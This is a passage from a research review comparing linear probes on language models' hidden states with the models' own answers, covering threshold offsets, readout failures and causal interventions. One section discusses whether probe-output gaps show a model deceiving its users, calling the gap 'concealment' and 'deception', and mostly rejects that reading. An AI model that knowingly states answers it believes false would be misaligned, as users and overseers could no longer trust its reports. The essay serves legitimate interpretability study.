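If the random score is 0.5, the probe's score is unchanged. If a probe scores 0.90 and its random counterpart scores 0.60, the corrected score is 0.72.

On syntax, the probes scored 97 percent at the final layer, while prompted answers were right 56.1 percent of the time, not far above guessing. Sentence probabilities scored in between. The probes' figure is an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, so the two percentages are not quite comparable, but that difference can't explain a gap of 41 points. Chat training hardly changed the probes' scores but clearly improved the prompted answers about grammar, perhaps by teaching the models to express what they already encoded. It made little difference on questions about meaning, such as whether a helmet or a cap can absorb shocks.

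He and colleagues go too far in proposing the probe's score as a ground truth for competence. Their probes learned from thousands of labeled sentences, while the prompted models received no such training. Competence is also supposed to explain what a system does, but a model may not use the information a probe can decode.

The gap between 97 and 56 percent does not establish a readout failure either. The probe read a hidden state that the model computed after a single sentence, while the prompted answer came from a different hidden state, at the end of a prompt with two sentences and a question. That second state may not have contained the right answer. Ding and Zhang's smoking example is better evidence on this point because the probe's Yes and the model's No came from the same run.

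### Three obstacles

Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behavior meets the standard for a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They do not tie competence to any one measurement. Judging a failure therefore requires asking what got in the way, and they distinguish three kinds of obstacle.

An auxiliary task demand is a requirement that has nothing to do with the ability under test but lowers the score. For example, a model asked to pick the grammatical sentence by answering "1" or "2" must favor that sentence, make an explicit judgment, and match it to the right number. People meet these demands so easily that researchers may overlook them. Researchers can also disagree about which demands are auxiliary. Language models do well on puzzles in which one string of letters changes and another has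 to change in the same way, but they do worse when the puzzle uses a shuffled alphabet. One team took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly.

A computational bottleneck is a limit on how much calculation a model can do before it answers. A transformer that answers immediately makes only one pass through its layers, and some problems need more steps. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal calculation before choosing a word. In one test sentence, someone putting glow sticks into jars needs larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model scores "jars" higher than "glow sticks" as the thing that was too big. After more repetitions, it scores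 "glow sticks", the correct answer, higher.

In mechanistic interference, the model has a process that would solve the problem, but another process disrupts it. The evidence comes from small transformers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. These networks memorize the sums in their training data and also develop a general method. Even after a network has developed the general method, the memorized answers can cause errors on new sums until further training removes the memorized answers. Millière and Rathkopf compare this failure to the difficulty a bilingual child has with a vocabulary test when words from the other language intrude.

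### Katzir's objection

In 2023 the linguist Roni Katzir denied that language models have a competence distinct from their performance. Hu and Levy quote Katzir's argument that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". A person who misreads a doubly nested sentence can read it again and get it right. Katzir gave ChatGPT such a sentence, about a mouse, a cat and a dog, and after it failed, told it to think a bit longer. The reply contained an apology and the same claim that the sentence made no sense. Hu and Levy take the underlying point to be that a model's weights and the preceding text completely determine its next-word probabilities. Those probabilities therefore don't vary with anything like a person's tiredness or alertness.

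However, ChatGPT did not use the extra time to work on the sentence. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Each token of reasoning requires another pass through the layers, and later passes can use what earlier ones produced, so these models do get useful extra time.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested such models on nested sentences. They wrote 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half describe familiar events, such as a mouse evading a cat, and the other half describe odd ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. Easy questions ask who did what, and hard ones ask about chains of causes. With six nested clauses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave these percentages of correct answers with its extended thinking switched off and on:

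| Questions | Events | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Familiar | 80.9 | 94.6 |
| Easy | Odd | 43.0 | 91.9 |
| Hard | Familiar | 18.0 | 58.8 |
| Hard | Odd | 15.6 | 60.8 |

On the easy questions, the model scored 38 points higher when the events were familiar with thinking off, and less than 3 points higher with it on. Without thinking, it apparently relied on what usually happens, and with thinking it mostly followed the grammar. This refutes Katzir's claim as a general statement about language models. The same model gained up to 49 points on the construction Katzir had used.

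Reasoning for longer before answering does not always make a model more accurate. When Amouyal and colleagues raised GPT-5 from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose by an average of 23.6 points across seven difficult sentence types. On sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", which tempt readers to think that the man hunted the deer, it rose from 32 to 87 percent. But the smallest Qwen3 model lost an average of 25.7 points when it reasoned first. Villuri and colleagues also found that extended reasoning helped on their logic test, whereas *LingGym* (2025) found no clear benefit on tasks modeled on linguists' fieldwork. Claude also got worse on some simple questions. Madhusudan and colleagues found reasoning transcripts in which a model correctly counted the people and things mentioned in a sentence, then kept reasoning and abandoned the correct answer.

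Part of Katzir's point still holds. A model that answers immediately produces the same probabilities each time it is given the same text, so it doesn't get a second attempt the way a person does by rereading. And if reasoning improves a model's answer, that does not show that the model had the right answer before it started to reason. Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who cannot solve a math problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. The student knew how to solve the problem but did not have the answer before writing out the work.

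### Performance errors that are not slips

The student working without paper and the speaker who says "Sydney" for "Canberra" both fail at something they are competent to do. Only the speaker's error is a slip, because only the speaker had the right answer in mind when giving the wrong one.

Every slip is a performance error, because the speaker was able to say the intended word but did not. Slips are judged against what the speaker meant to say, so a slip is still an error when the resulting sentence is true.

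But many performance errors are not slips. A voter might misread a badly designed ballot and mark the second box, believing that it belongs to the candidate in the first row. The voter knows whom to vote for, and a clearer ballot would have prevented the error, but the voter marked the box they meant to mark. If the voter had aimed for the first box and marked the second out of habit, that would have been a slip.

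A model that gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability but answers with the wrong number may have mishandled the answer format, like the voter who misread the ballot, or it may not have compared the two sentences at all. Neither explanation requires a wrong answer to displace a right one on the way to the output. A better answer format might well fix the problem, which would be good evidence of competence, but it would not make the original failure a slip.

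Mechanistic interference is a better candidate for a slip, because one process promotes the right answer and another interferes with it. Even then, the right answer may never have been strong enough to reach the output. To call the failure a slip, researchers would have to trace the calculation through the layers and find where the model was on course to give one answer before another replaced it.

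## Where a correct answer is lost between hidden state and output

The last part of that calculation, from the final hidden state to the chosen word, is the easiest to trace because it is just one multiplication and one comparison. In one small model, most of the information about the right answer remained after the multiplication but was lost in the comparison. Other models lose answers earlier, or in ways that have little to do with either step.

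### One answer through the readout

Suppose a model has to answer YES or NO. Subtracting the NO column of the unembedding matrix from the YES column gives a single list of weights, u. The margin for a final hidden state h is then

m = u·h = z_YES − z_NO

If the program always picks the higher-scoring of the two words, it outputs YES when m is positive and NO when m is negative. The hidden state may hold a lot of information about the question, but it can affect the answer only through the sign of m.

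A correct answer can therefore get lost in two ways. The weights in u may be zero for the numbers that distinguish YES cases from NO cases, so m doesn't reflect the difference. Or m may reflect the difference well, but zero is the wrong threshold for separating the cases.

An invented example shows how the cutoff alone can cause wrong answers even when the margin separates valid from invalid conclusions well. A model judges whether conclusions follow from their premises, and half of them do. Valid conclusions have an average margin of 6 and invalid ones an average of 4. Within each group, the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers NO to an invalid conclusion only if the margin falls below zero, which is four standard deviations below the group's average and happens about three times in 100,000. The model therefore answers YES almost every time and is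 right about half the time.

Its margins are still informative. A random valid conclusion has a higher margin than a random invalid one 92 percent of the time, so the AUC is 0.92. If the threshold moves from 0 to 5, the model will accept 84 percent of the valid conclusions and reject 84 percent of the invalid ones. Its accuracy rises from 50 to 84 percent, although the hidden states, the weights and the order of the margins don't change.

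A threshold offset is a shift of all the margins to one side of the decision point. Its size is the average margin divided by the standard deviation of all the margins together. In the example, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the offset is about 3.5 standard deviations.

### The model that always answered YES

Villuri and colleagues found this fault in Qwen3-0.6B, the model that accepted all 1,200 conclusions in their logic test. Each prompt listed some premises and a candidate conclusion, and required a one-word answer, YES or NO. They made each invalid conclusion by changing one thing in a valid one, most often by reversing the claim. The subtlest changes kept the same words but swapped their roles. For example, an application that builds and a module marked as tested became a module that builds and an application marked as tested.

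The model also answered YES when the prompt gave the two options in the opposite order, and it answered YES to 503 more invalid conclusions generated by fixed rules. The margins in the main test had an AUC of 0.887, but this did not improve the answers because the margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent by changing only the threshold, from zero to about 2.9. They measured this on forms of argument that they had not used to choose the threshold. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well, and it requires no labeled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

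No other threshold could have done much better. The average margins of the valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart, and for two bell curves that far apart, the best threshold classifies about 81 percent of cases correctly. The probe's direction separated the two groups by 2.28 standard deviations, so u's direction was also somewhat off. In the larger Qwen3-4B, u separated the groups as well as the probe's direction did.

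The probe detected some cues unrelated to logic. For example, a sentence with its claim reversed may sound implausible whatever the premises are. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompts, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises included. The premises mattered much more for invalid conclusions made by swapping roles, where the AUC was 0.592 without them and 0.915 with them. So the model computed something about whether a conclusion follows, but the probe's overall AUC of 0.964 overstates how much.

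### What worked examples and reasoning change

Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised the same model's accuracy to about 81 percent, the same as moving the threshold did. The results match because the examples almost entirely removed the offset, which fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, while the AUC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The conclusions also stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between their margins with and without the examples.

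These examples mostly shifted the margins so that zero became a sensible cutoff. They seem to have taught very little logic, whereas Lampinen's examples may have taught the models part of the task.

When the model could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, it got 90.2 percent right. No threshold on its original margins could have achieved that, so the reasoning must have improved the ranking and not only the cutoff. The result is close to the probe's 89.8 percent, but the model may have worked out the answers afresh instead of retrieving the information the probe detected.

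### Ninety prompts and a maze

If the cutoff is the problem, accuracy should depend on the offset even when the ranking stays the same. Villuri and colleagues tested this with five models from three families, using three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and two orders for the options. Across the 90 of 120 combinations where the labels were words with a relevant meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). Once the offset passed about two standard deviations, the models did no better than guessing.

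Part of this relation is arithmetic, since a large enough offset will bring any model down to chance. The experiment also showed that rewording a prompt changed the offset much more than it changed the ranking. For Qwen3-4B, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 10.7 percentage points, and refitting the threshold for each prompt reduced it to 2.2. Refitting is necessary because a threshold that works for one phrasing may be wrong for another.

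The evidence in this case suggests that training models to please users does not explain why they say YES too often. Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before that training, while Qwen3-4B had almost none at the same stage.

The maze task controlled for plausible-sounding conclusions. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model has to judge whether a statement about the ant's final position is true. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone could not reveal that a statement was false. A probe given only the position got an AUC of 0.500, which is chance.

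Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so there was little to recover. That result is reassuring, because a method that finds hidden answers everywhere would be useless. On paths of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. More than half of the probe's advantage over chance was missing from the margin, a much larger share than on the logic test. The finding that most of the "hidden" answer is already in the logits may therefore not hold for other tasks.

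### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues compare the AUC of its margin with that of a probe to distinguish three regimes. In miscalibration, the margin ranks the cases well and only the threshold is wrong. In misalignment, which they also call concealment, a probe ranks the cases well but the margin does not. In absence, neither the probe nor the margin ranks them well.

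A hidden state of two numbers can illustrate misalignment. Suppose the first number is 1 for every valid conclusion and −1 for every invalid one, and the second is independent of validity. If u is (0, 3), the margin is three times the second number. A probe can read the answer perfectly from the first number, but the margin's AUC is 0.5, and no threshold on the margin can separate valid from invalid conclusions better than chance.

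Real models can fall between these regimes. On the logic test, Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated and slightly misaligned. "Absence" means only that a linear probe can't find the information, which might still be there in a form that no weighted sum can pick out.

Misalignment may be common in models that are still in training. *Learning to Read Out* tracks Pythia, a family of models with published versions from many stages of training. After "The keys to the cabinet", one hidden state from early in training favors "is" with the readout from the same stage, but "are" when the researchers substitute the readout from the end of training. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, when the model itself still chose between singular and plural verbs at chance.

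According to the paper, hidden states separated the two cases along a direction the readout had not yet learned to use. The accuracies alone would also fit a model that always picked the singular verb, which would be a threshold offset. Training small models with a faster-learning readout made a similar gap close sooner, which supports the paper's explanation. The gap mostly disappears later in training, so it cannot be the usual reason finished models give wrong answers.

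### Reversed labels and missing answers

Thirty of the 120 combinations used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that does not. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it carried a lot of information about the answer but nearly always pointed to the wrong symbol. The model apparently distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but swapped their symbols. Moving the threshold can't fix this, and accuracy stayed at about 50 percent after the correction.

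Qwen3-8B had a different problem. When the program allowed only YES or NO, it was right 94.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than Qwen3-4B. When it could write freely, its accuracy fell to 84.8 percent, below the smaller model's 93.2 percent. The researchers counted 113 of its 1,200 free replies as wrong because they contained neither answer. Among the rest, it was right 93.7 percent of the time. The larger model was mainly worse at following the instruction to answer in one word, but free-form accuracy alone would make it look worse at logic.

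Villuri and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, and their tasks were artificial and in English. The Qwen3 results suggest that threshold offsets may be mostly a problem in small models. But the larger models in the study had trouble with arbitrary labels, and free-form replies caused problems only at 8B, so size alone does not guarantee that a model will output the correct answer encoded in its hidden state.

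### Several faults in the same system

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured how much accuracy each fault costs. They gave five models that accept audio recordings of actors and asked whether the speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. For each recording, they compared the model's answer with two alternatives. One was a rule, fitted to labeled examples, that could reweight and shift the logits of the four options. The other was a probe on the whole hidden state. These are some of the results on one of their two collections of recordings, in percent correct:

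| System | Model's answers | Fitted rule on the four logits | Probe on the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3 | 90.0 | 95.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7 | 73.3 | 87.1 |
| Phi-4-MM | 27.9 | 35.4 | 72.2 |

Qwen2-Audio lost most of its accuracy at the decision, although the logits contained enough information to do much better. Phi-4-MM lost most of its accuracy earlier, because the four logits carried little information about emotion. Averaged over all five models and both collections, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points at the decision and about 18 between the hidden state and the logits.

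The comparison is not quite fair, because a probe can use thousands of numbers and the rule only the differences between four logits. Peng and Nuchged therefore also compared sets of three directions at an intermediate layer of Phi-4-MM. The three that determine the differences between the options gave 34.2 percent accuracy on new speakers. Three others, which the researchers chose using labels and which the readout does not use, gave 66.8 percent. Phi-4-MM does seem to be misaligned on this task.

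Peng and Nuchged also tried a repair that needs no correct answers. They averaged the probability a model gave to each option over all the recordings and adjusted the logits to offset its overall preference for some options. This assumes that the four emotions are about equally common, as they were here. Accuracy rose in all ten cases, by 1 to 14 points. These gains were 27 to 87 percent of those from the fitted rule, so a constant preference for some options explained part, but not all, of the loss at the decision.

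### Separate directions for the right answer and the chosen one

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) traced the problem to a point before the readout. They trained two probes on the same hidden states, a knowledge probe to predict the correct option and a prediction probe to predict the option the model would choose.

The gap between the model's accuracy and the knowledge probe's varied by subject. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct option 56.7 percent of the time, and the probe was right 76.3 percent of the time. On questions designed to reveal stereotypes about age, the model scored 59.9 percent and the probe 89.1 percent. But on four of the five tests of factual knowledge, which covered subjects such as science and medicine, the two scored within one point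 of each other. If models routinely computed right answers and then lost them, those tests should show a gap too.

Part of the gap on the stereotype questions looks like a bias against answering that the text does not provide enough information, which is the correct answer to about half of them. Llama chose that option in 13 to 27 percent of cases, while the knowledge probes predicted it in 38 to 51 percent. Adding a constant to that option's logit might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the main experiments did not include this comparison.

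Each probe assigns a list of weights to every option, and these lists define directions in the hidden state. The angle between the knowledge directions and the prediction directions averaged 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers. In the later layers it approached 90, as it would for unrelated directions. For Llama, tests with wider angles also had larger gaps. Some of that correlation is expected, because when a model is nearly always right, the two probes learn from almost the same labels and their directions should be similar.

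A stronger reason to take the directions seriously is that editing them changes the answers. Park and colleagues' method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to a hidden state that gives the prediction directions the scores the knowledge directions had. If the columns of W_know and W_pred hold the two probes' weights, and constants are left out, the new state h′ has to satisfy

W_predᵀ h′ = W_knowᵀ h

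With this edit in six layers, Llama's accuracy rose from 56.7 to 73.5 percent on TruthfulQA and from 59.9 to 76.8 percent on the questions about age. Qwen2.5 7B gained less on TruthfulQA, from 58.8 to 64.1 percent, even though its knowledge probe scored 80.1.

The directions the edit changes are at angles of 65 to 70 degrees to those that set the logits of symbols such as "A", so the edit does not work mainly by raising a symbol's logit. Directions learned on TruthfulQA, which has numbered options, also improved agreement between model and probe on the age questions, which have lettered options. The fault, or at least a place where researchers can correct it, is therefore in the middle of the network, before the model has settled on a symbol.

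### When the text gives the answer away

All these tests limit the model to a few possible answers. Without that limit, a probe that predicts whether an answer is correct may give researchers no information they couldn't get from the text.

Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and trained probes on the hidden states to predict which ones were correct. They also trained a classifier on ten surface features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete. For Qwen3-4B, with correctness judged by two other language models, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 and the probes only 0.818. The surface features did better because these models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which can be detected from the text alone.

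The probes also looked better than they should have when the researchers counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference answer, because keyword overlap is partly a property of the surface text. Hidden states may still contain information about free-form answers, but a high probe score in that setting is weak evidence of a hidden answer.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Structured but Silent* by probing before the model had written anything. The probes classified what each request would require, for example whether it needed outside information or would change something, such as a booking. They got all three parts of the classification right for 92 to 95 percent of the requests, and the same models did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests in words. But the probes were trained on 1,600 examples and the prompts contained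 four, so some of the difference may come from the probes' training and not from information lost before the output.

### Facts that a model ranks first and never produces

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared many short answers to the same question, which makes surface features less of a problem. They asked models about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or who made a vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then tested how well different scores ranked the correct answers above the incorrect ones:

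K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
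| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. The generation probabilities rank the correct answer higher in three of them, so K is 0.375. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

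On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best score based on the model's output probabilities. This is a relative difference, like the one between 0.50 and 0.70, and it varied widely by model: 57 percent for Gemma, 48 for Mistral and 14 for Llama. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5 percent. For Llama in particular, asking the model whether a proposed answer was true recovered much of what the probe found.

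For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list. For 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every incorrect one, although the model had never produced it. For 7.2 percent of all questions, the model also gave this answer a probability below 1 percent.

Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts the model knows perfectly but fails to generate. The result is surprising, but it does not establish a readout failure. The probe read a hidden state that the model computed after receiving both the question and the proposed answer, so it tested recognition. It did not test whether the right answer was anywhere in the hidden state from which the model generated "BMW".

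In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) gave eight models factual questions and examined the hidden states just before the first word of each answer. One of their methods, the logit lens, applies the model's final readout to an intermediate layer, as if the calculation had stopped there. They counted a failure as readable if the correct first token scored higher in the middle layers than the answers to other questions of the same kind. By this measure, 23 to 42 percent of the failures were readable, depending on the model. The figure was 27 to 31 percent with a trained probe, and still 10 to 15 percent with a control probe trained on random labels.

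They then raised the correct token's score in the final hidden state to the level typical of the model's successes. This put the correct first token ahead in 83 to 92 percent of failures, but only 30 to 38 percent of the full answers were correct. The edit also worked on failures that were not readable, and in matched pairs it worked less often on the readable ones. Its success shows that a higher score is enough to change the first token, but it doesn't show that the model had nearly chosen that token, because the researchers had to specify which token to raise.

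Larger models seem to have a similar difficulty with facts, though the evidence comes only from their behavior. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they didn't reason first. For instance, a model might be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Such reversed questions were no harder than ordinary ones when they came with a list of options.

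The definitions account for some of this gap. A model counted as encoding a fact if it succeeded at either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it answered four different questions correctly. Still, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that models could not recall directly, and far fewer of the facts they had not encoded. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes such gains to the extra computation that more tokens allow and to the recall of related facts, which makes the right one easier to reach. A model that invents false facts while reasoning is more likely to give a wrong final answer.

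### Biased judges and lost targets

Qwen3-0.6B's answers on the logic test resemble the verdicts of a judge who weighs the evidence sensibly but convicts everyone because he sets the bar for conviction far too low. YES led NO by a smaller margin for invalid conclusions than for valid ones, but NO never came out ahead, so YES did not displace a NO that the readout was about to produce. In Dell's model of speech, by contrast, "cat" wins on most attempts and loses to "dog" only when noise intervenes. A threshold offset has no such normal case from which the error departs. The constant preferences that Peng and Nuchged corrected are also threshold offsets.

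Reversed labels are more like a voter misreading a ballot, since the judgment may be sound but the mark goes in the wrong box every time. Replies with neither answer are failures to follow an instruction. A fact that a model ranks first but never generates resembles the tip-of-the-tongue state, because recognition succeeds and production fails. But a speaker stuck on "periscope" knows the word is missing, whereas Gemma gave the wrong answer, "BMW," a probability of 76 percent.

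The closest parallel to losing a target during speech is an error in which the correct answer is decodable partway through the network but the model outputs a different one. Some of Ruscio and Thompson's readable failures fit this description, as do some of the multiple-choice errors that Park and colleagues corrected. In Llama, the correct option became decodable at earlier layers than the option the model chose. We would expect this order if the target came first and something else replaced it, but also if two calculations ran side by side and only one of them ever led to the output.

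Occasional errors by a model that is usually right are also better candidates than 1,200 identical answers. Qwen3-4B got 82 of the 1,200 logic questions wrong, and a probe gave the right answer to 52 of those (63 percent). But the probe was right on 95 percent of the whole test, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 questions that the model answered correctly. A probe that disagrees with the model may therefore not have found what the model was about to say. To find out, researchers have to change the decoded answer and check whether the output changes to match.

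The faults call for different repairs, so a repair that works is some evidence of which fault was present:

| Fault | Symptom | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold offset | The model gives one answer nearly every time, but its margins rank the cases well | Move the threshold, or add worked examples that recenter the margins |
| Misalignment | A probe ranks the cases well and the margin does not | Edit the hidden state, or train the readout further |
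| Absence | Neither the probe nor the margin ranks the cases well | None at the readout |
| Reversed labels | The margin ranks the cases well but backwards | Use answer labels with a relevant meaning |
| No answer in the reply | Accuracy is lower in free text than in a forced choice | Restrict the output to the permitted answers |
| Fact recognized but not recalled | The right answer ranks first when supplied, but the model rarely or never generates it | Let the model reason first, which recovers some of the facts |

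## Whether the decoded answer was the one the model was trying to give

An error is a slip only if the model was trying to give a different answer, and a probe alone cannot show what it was trying to say. In the smoking example, Ding and Zhang's probe could have returned Yes whether the model was initially going to answer Yes or was going to answer No all along.

### Why decodable does not mean used

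Researchers train a probe on labeled examples of the task but don't retrain the model's readout, so the probe can be more accurate than the model by combining information that the model never combined.

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the right answer. For example, if patients in danger write longer messages, a probe that tracks message length would predict danger fairly well, even if the model never assessed the danger.

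The shuffled-label control checks whether a probe is just memorizing. Ding and Zhang gave each cause-effect pair, such as smoking and lung cancer, a random label, then trained new probes on these labels and tested them on separate questions. The control probes averaged 64 to 69 percent. These scores were above 50 percent because 13 of the 31 pairs appeared in both the training and test sets, and a probe that memorized those and guessed the rest would score about 71 percent. The real probes scored 98 to 100 percent in the same check, so memorizing pairs can't explain their results.

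But the control does not rule out that the probe detected something correlated with the right answer rather than the answer itself. If the real probe relied entirely on message length, for example, the control probe would still fail, because length has no relation to random labels. The control also does not show that the model uses what the probe found.

### An early case against calling the gap a lie

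By 2023 several researchers had found that probes were somewhat better than models' own answers at telling true statements from false ones, and some compared this gap to deception. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked whether the comparison was fair. In their example, a model is asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer. It gives "yes" a 70 percent probability, while a probe on its hidden state gives a 90 percent probability that "yes" is incorrect.

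They tested two models that are now old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions, and sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was:

| Type of disagreement | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confabulation | The model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure |
| "Deception" | The model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right |
| Heterogeneity | One of the two is confidently right and the other is unsure |

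Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, a crowdsourced collection of true and false claims, where the probe also made many errors. GPT-J's own answers on CREAK were right 50.4 percent of the time, the accuracy a threshold offset would produce. Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt might change the result substantially.

They give three reasons against calling these disagreements lies. First, if a model knew the truth and concealed it, the probe should be confidently right when the model is confidently wrong, and this was rare. Second, averaging the model's probabilities with the probe's improved accuracy in four of six comparisons. On science questions, GPT-J scored 84.1 percent, the probe 88.6 and the combination 90.5, so the model's answers contained correct information that the probe had missed. Third, they put "deception" in quotation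 marks because even a confident disagreement is not enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.

The researchers also tested whether training explained the probe's advantage. When they trained GPT2-XL itself on the questions, it scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on the science questions and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on the remaining set. Much of what looks like hidden knowledge may therefore be an effect of training on the questions.

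The same arguments count against calling these disagreements slips. If a model's answer and a probe's answer come from different calculations, and each is more accurate on some questions, we have no reason to treat the probe's answer as the one the model meant to give.

### What Causal Tongue-Tie measured

Ding and Zhang chose questions on which the probe and the model's own answer differ far more often. Their 80 test items describe situations that contradict common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They tested nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probe was right at least 96.9 percent of the time for every model, while the models' own answers were right 35.0 to 52.5 percent of the time. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

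However, the two percentages come from slightly different tasks. Each item has a question about whether one thing causes another and a reversed version that swaps cause and effect, and the probe learned to tell the two directions apart. The probe's score seems to cover both versions of each question, because some of its scores, such as 99.4 percent, are impossible with 80 prompts but correspond to 159 out of 160. The model's score covers 80 questions with a Yes or No answer. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the direction they trained the probe to find is partly confounded with the format of the question, so some of the probe's success may come from how the questions are phrased.

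They therefore rely on a stricter test, with six kinds of short story that separate real causes from mere correlations and from effects of a common cause. On 24 stories of each kind, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model itself were both always right. This is good evidence that the probe can detect causal direction, but it includes no case where the model encoded a right answer and gave a wrong one. When the prompts were terse, Mistral-7B wrongly answered Yes to every story about a mere correlation, while the probe stayed right. In another variant, the model's answers were all correct, but the probe was right 8.3 percent of the time.

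At the probe's layer, the answer was also not yet in a form the model could output. When the researchers applied the final readout to hidden states at intermediate layers, its accuracy was at best 58 percent, little better than chance. A probe trained on one wording of the questions averaged only 67 percent accuracy on four other wordings. If the model had settled on "Yes", the signal would probably depend less on the wording.

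### Erasing, pushing and replacing the hidden state

Ding and Zhang then intervened in Qwen2.5-7B to find out whether it uses the direction they had found.

The researchers first removed the direction from the hidden state. For 30 commonsense questions, they measured how much reversing the question changed the model's next-token probabilities. Removing the direction reduced this change by 96 percent, removing one built from nonsense stories reduced it by 32 percent, and removing a random one had almost no effect. So the direction does influence the output. But the researchers had built it from the differences between the hidden states of such question pairs, so removing it was bound to make the two states more alike. Because the test used commonsense questions, it also can't show what the direction does when common sense and the story conflict.

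Next they pushed the hidden state along the direction, to the value typical of commonsense questions. Accuracy rose from 50.0 to 51.2 percent with this push and was 48.7 percent with a stronger one. They do not conclude that the direction has no effect, because 80 items are too few to detect a change of less than about ten points. The first push was also small, since the two kinds of question differed by only about half a standard deviation along this direction.

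Finally, they took 42 questions the model had got wrong and replaced the whole hidden state at the last token with the state from a commonsense question it had got right. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers, while using the state from a randomly chosen question corrected 13.

The 57 percent does not show whether the original hidden state contained the right answer, because the replacement came after the last layer that processes the text. Only the readout remained, so the model's output depended entirely on the other question's hidden state. If that question's answer was Yes, the model now output Yes, and this counted as a correction whenever Yes was also right for the original question. The experiment confirms only that the final hidden state determines the output, which is true of every transformer.

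### Could a threshold offset explain the gap?

Ding and Zhang checked that the correct answers were balanced, with 47.5 percent of them Yes. They did not report the AUC of the margin between Yes and No, which would have shown directly whether the models' logits ranked the questions well. Their other figures give a partial answer:

| Model | Share of Yes answers | Accuracy | Accuracy if the margins ranked every question correctly |
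|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 100% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 48.7% | 71% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. Qwen2.5-7B answered Yes 56 times, and Yes was correct for 38 of the 80 questions. If its margins had ranked the questions perfectly, those 56 would have included all 38, leaving 18 errors and an accuracy of 77.5 percent. The model got half of the questions wrong, so a badly placed threshold cannot fully explain its errors, though it could explain those of the two models that always answered Yes.

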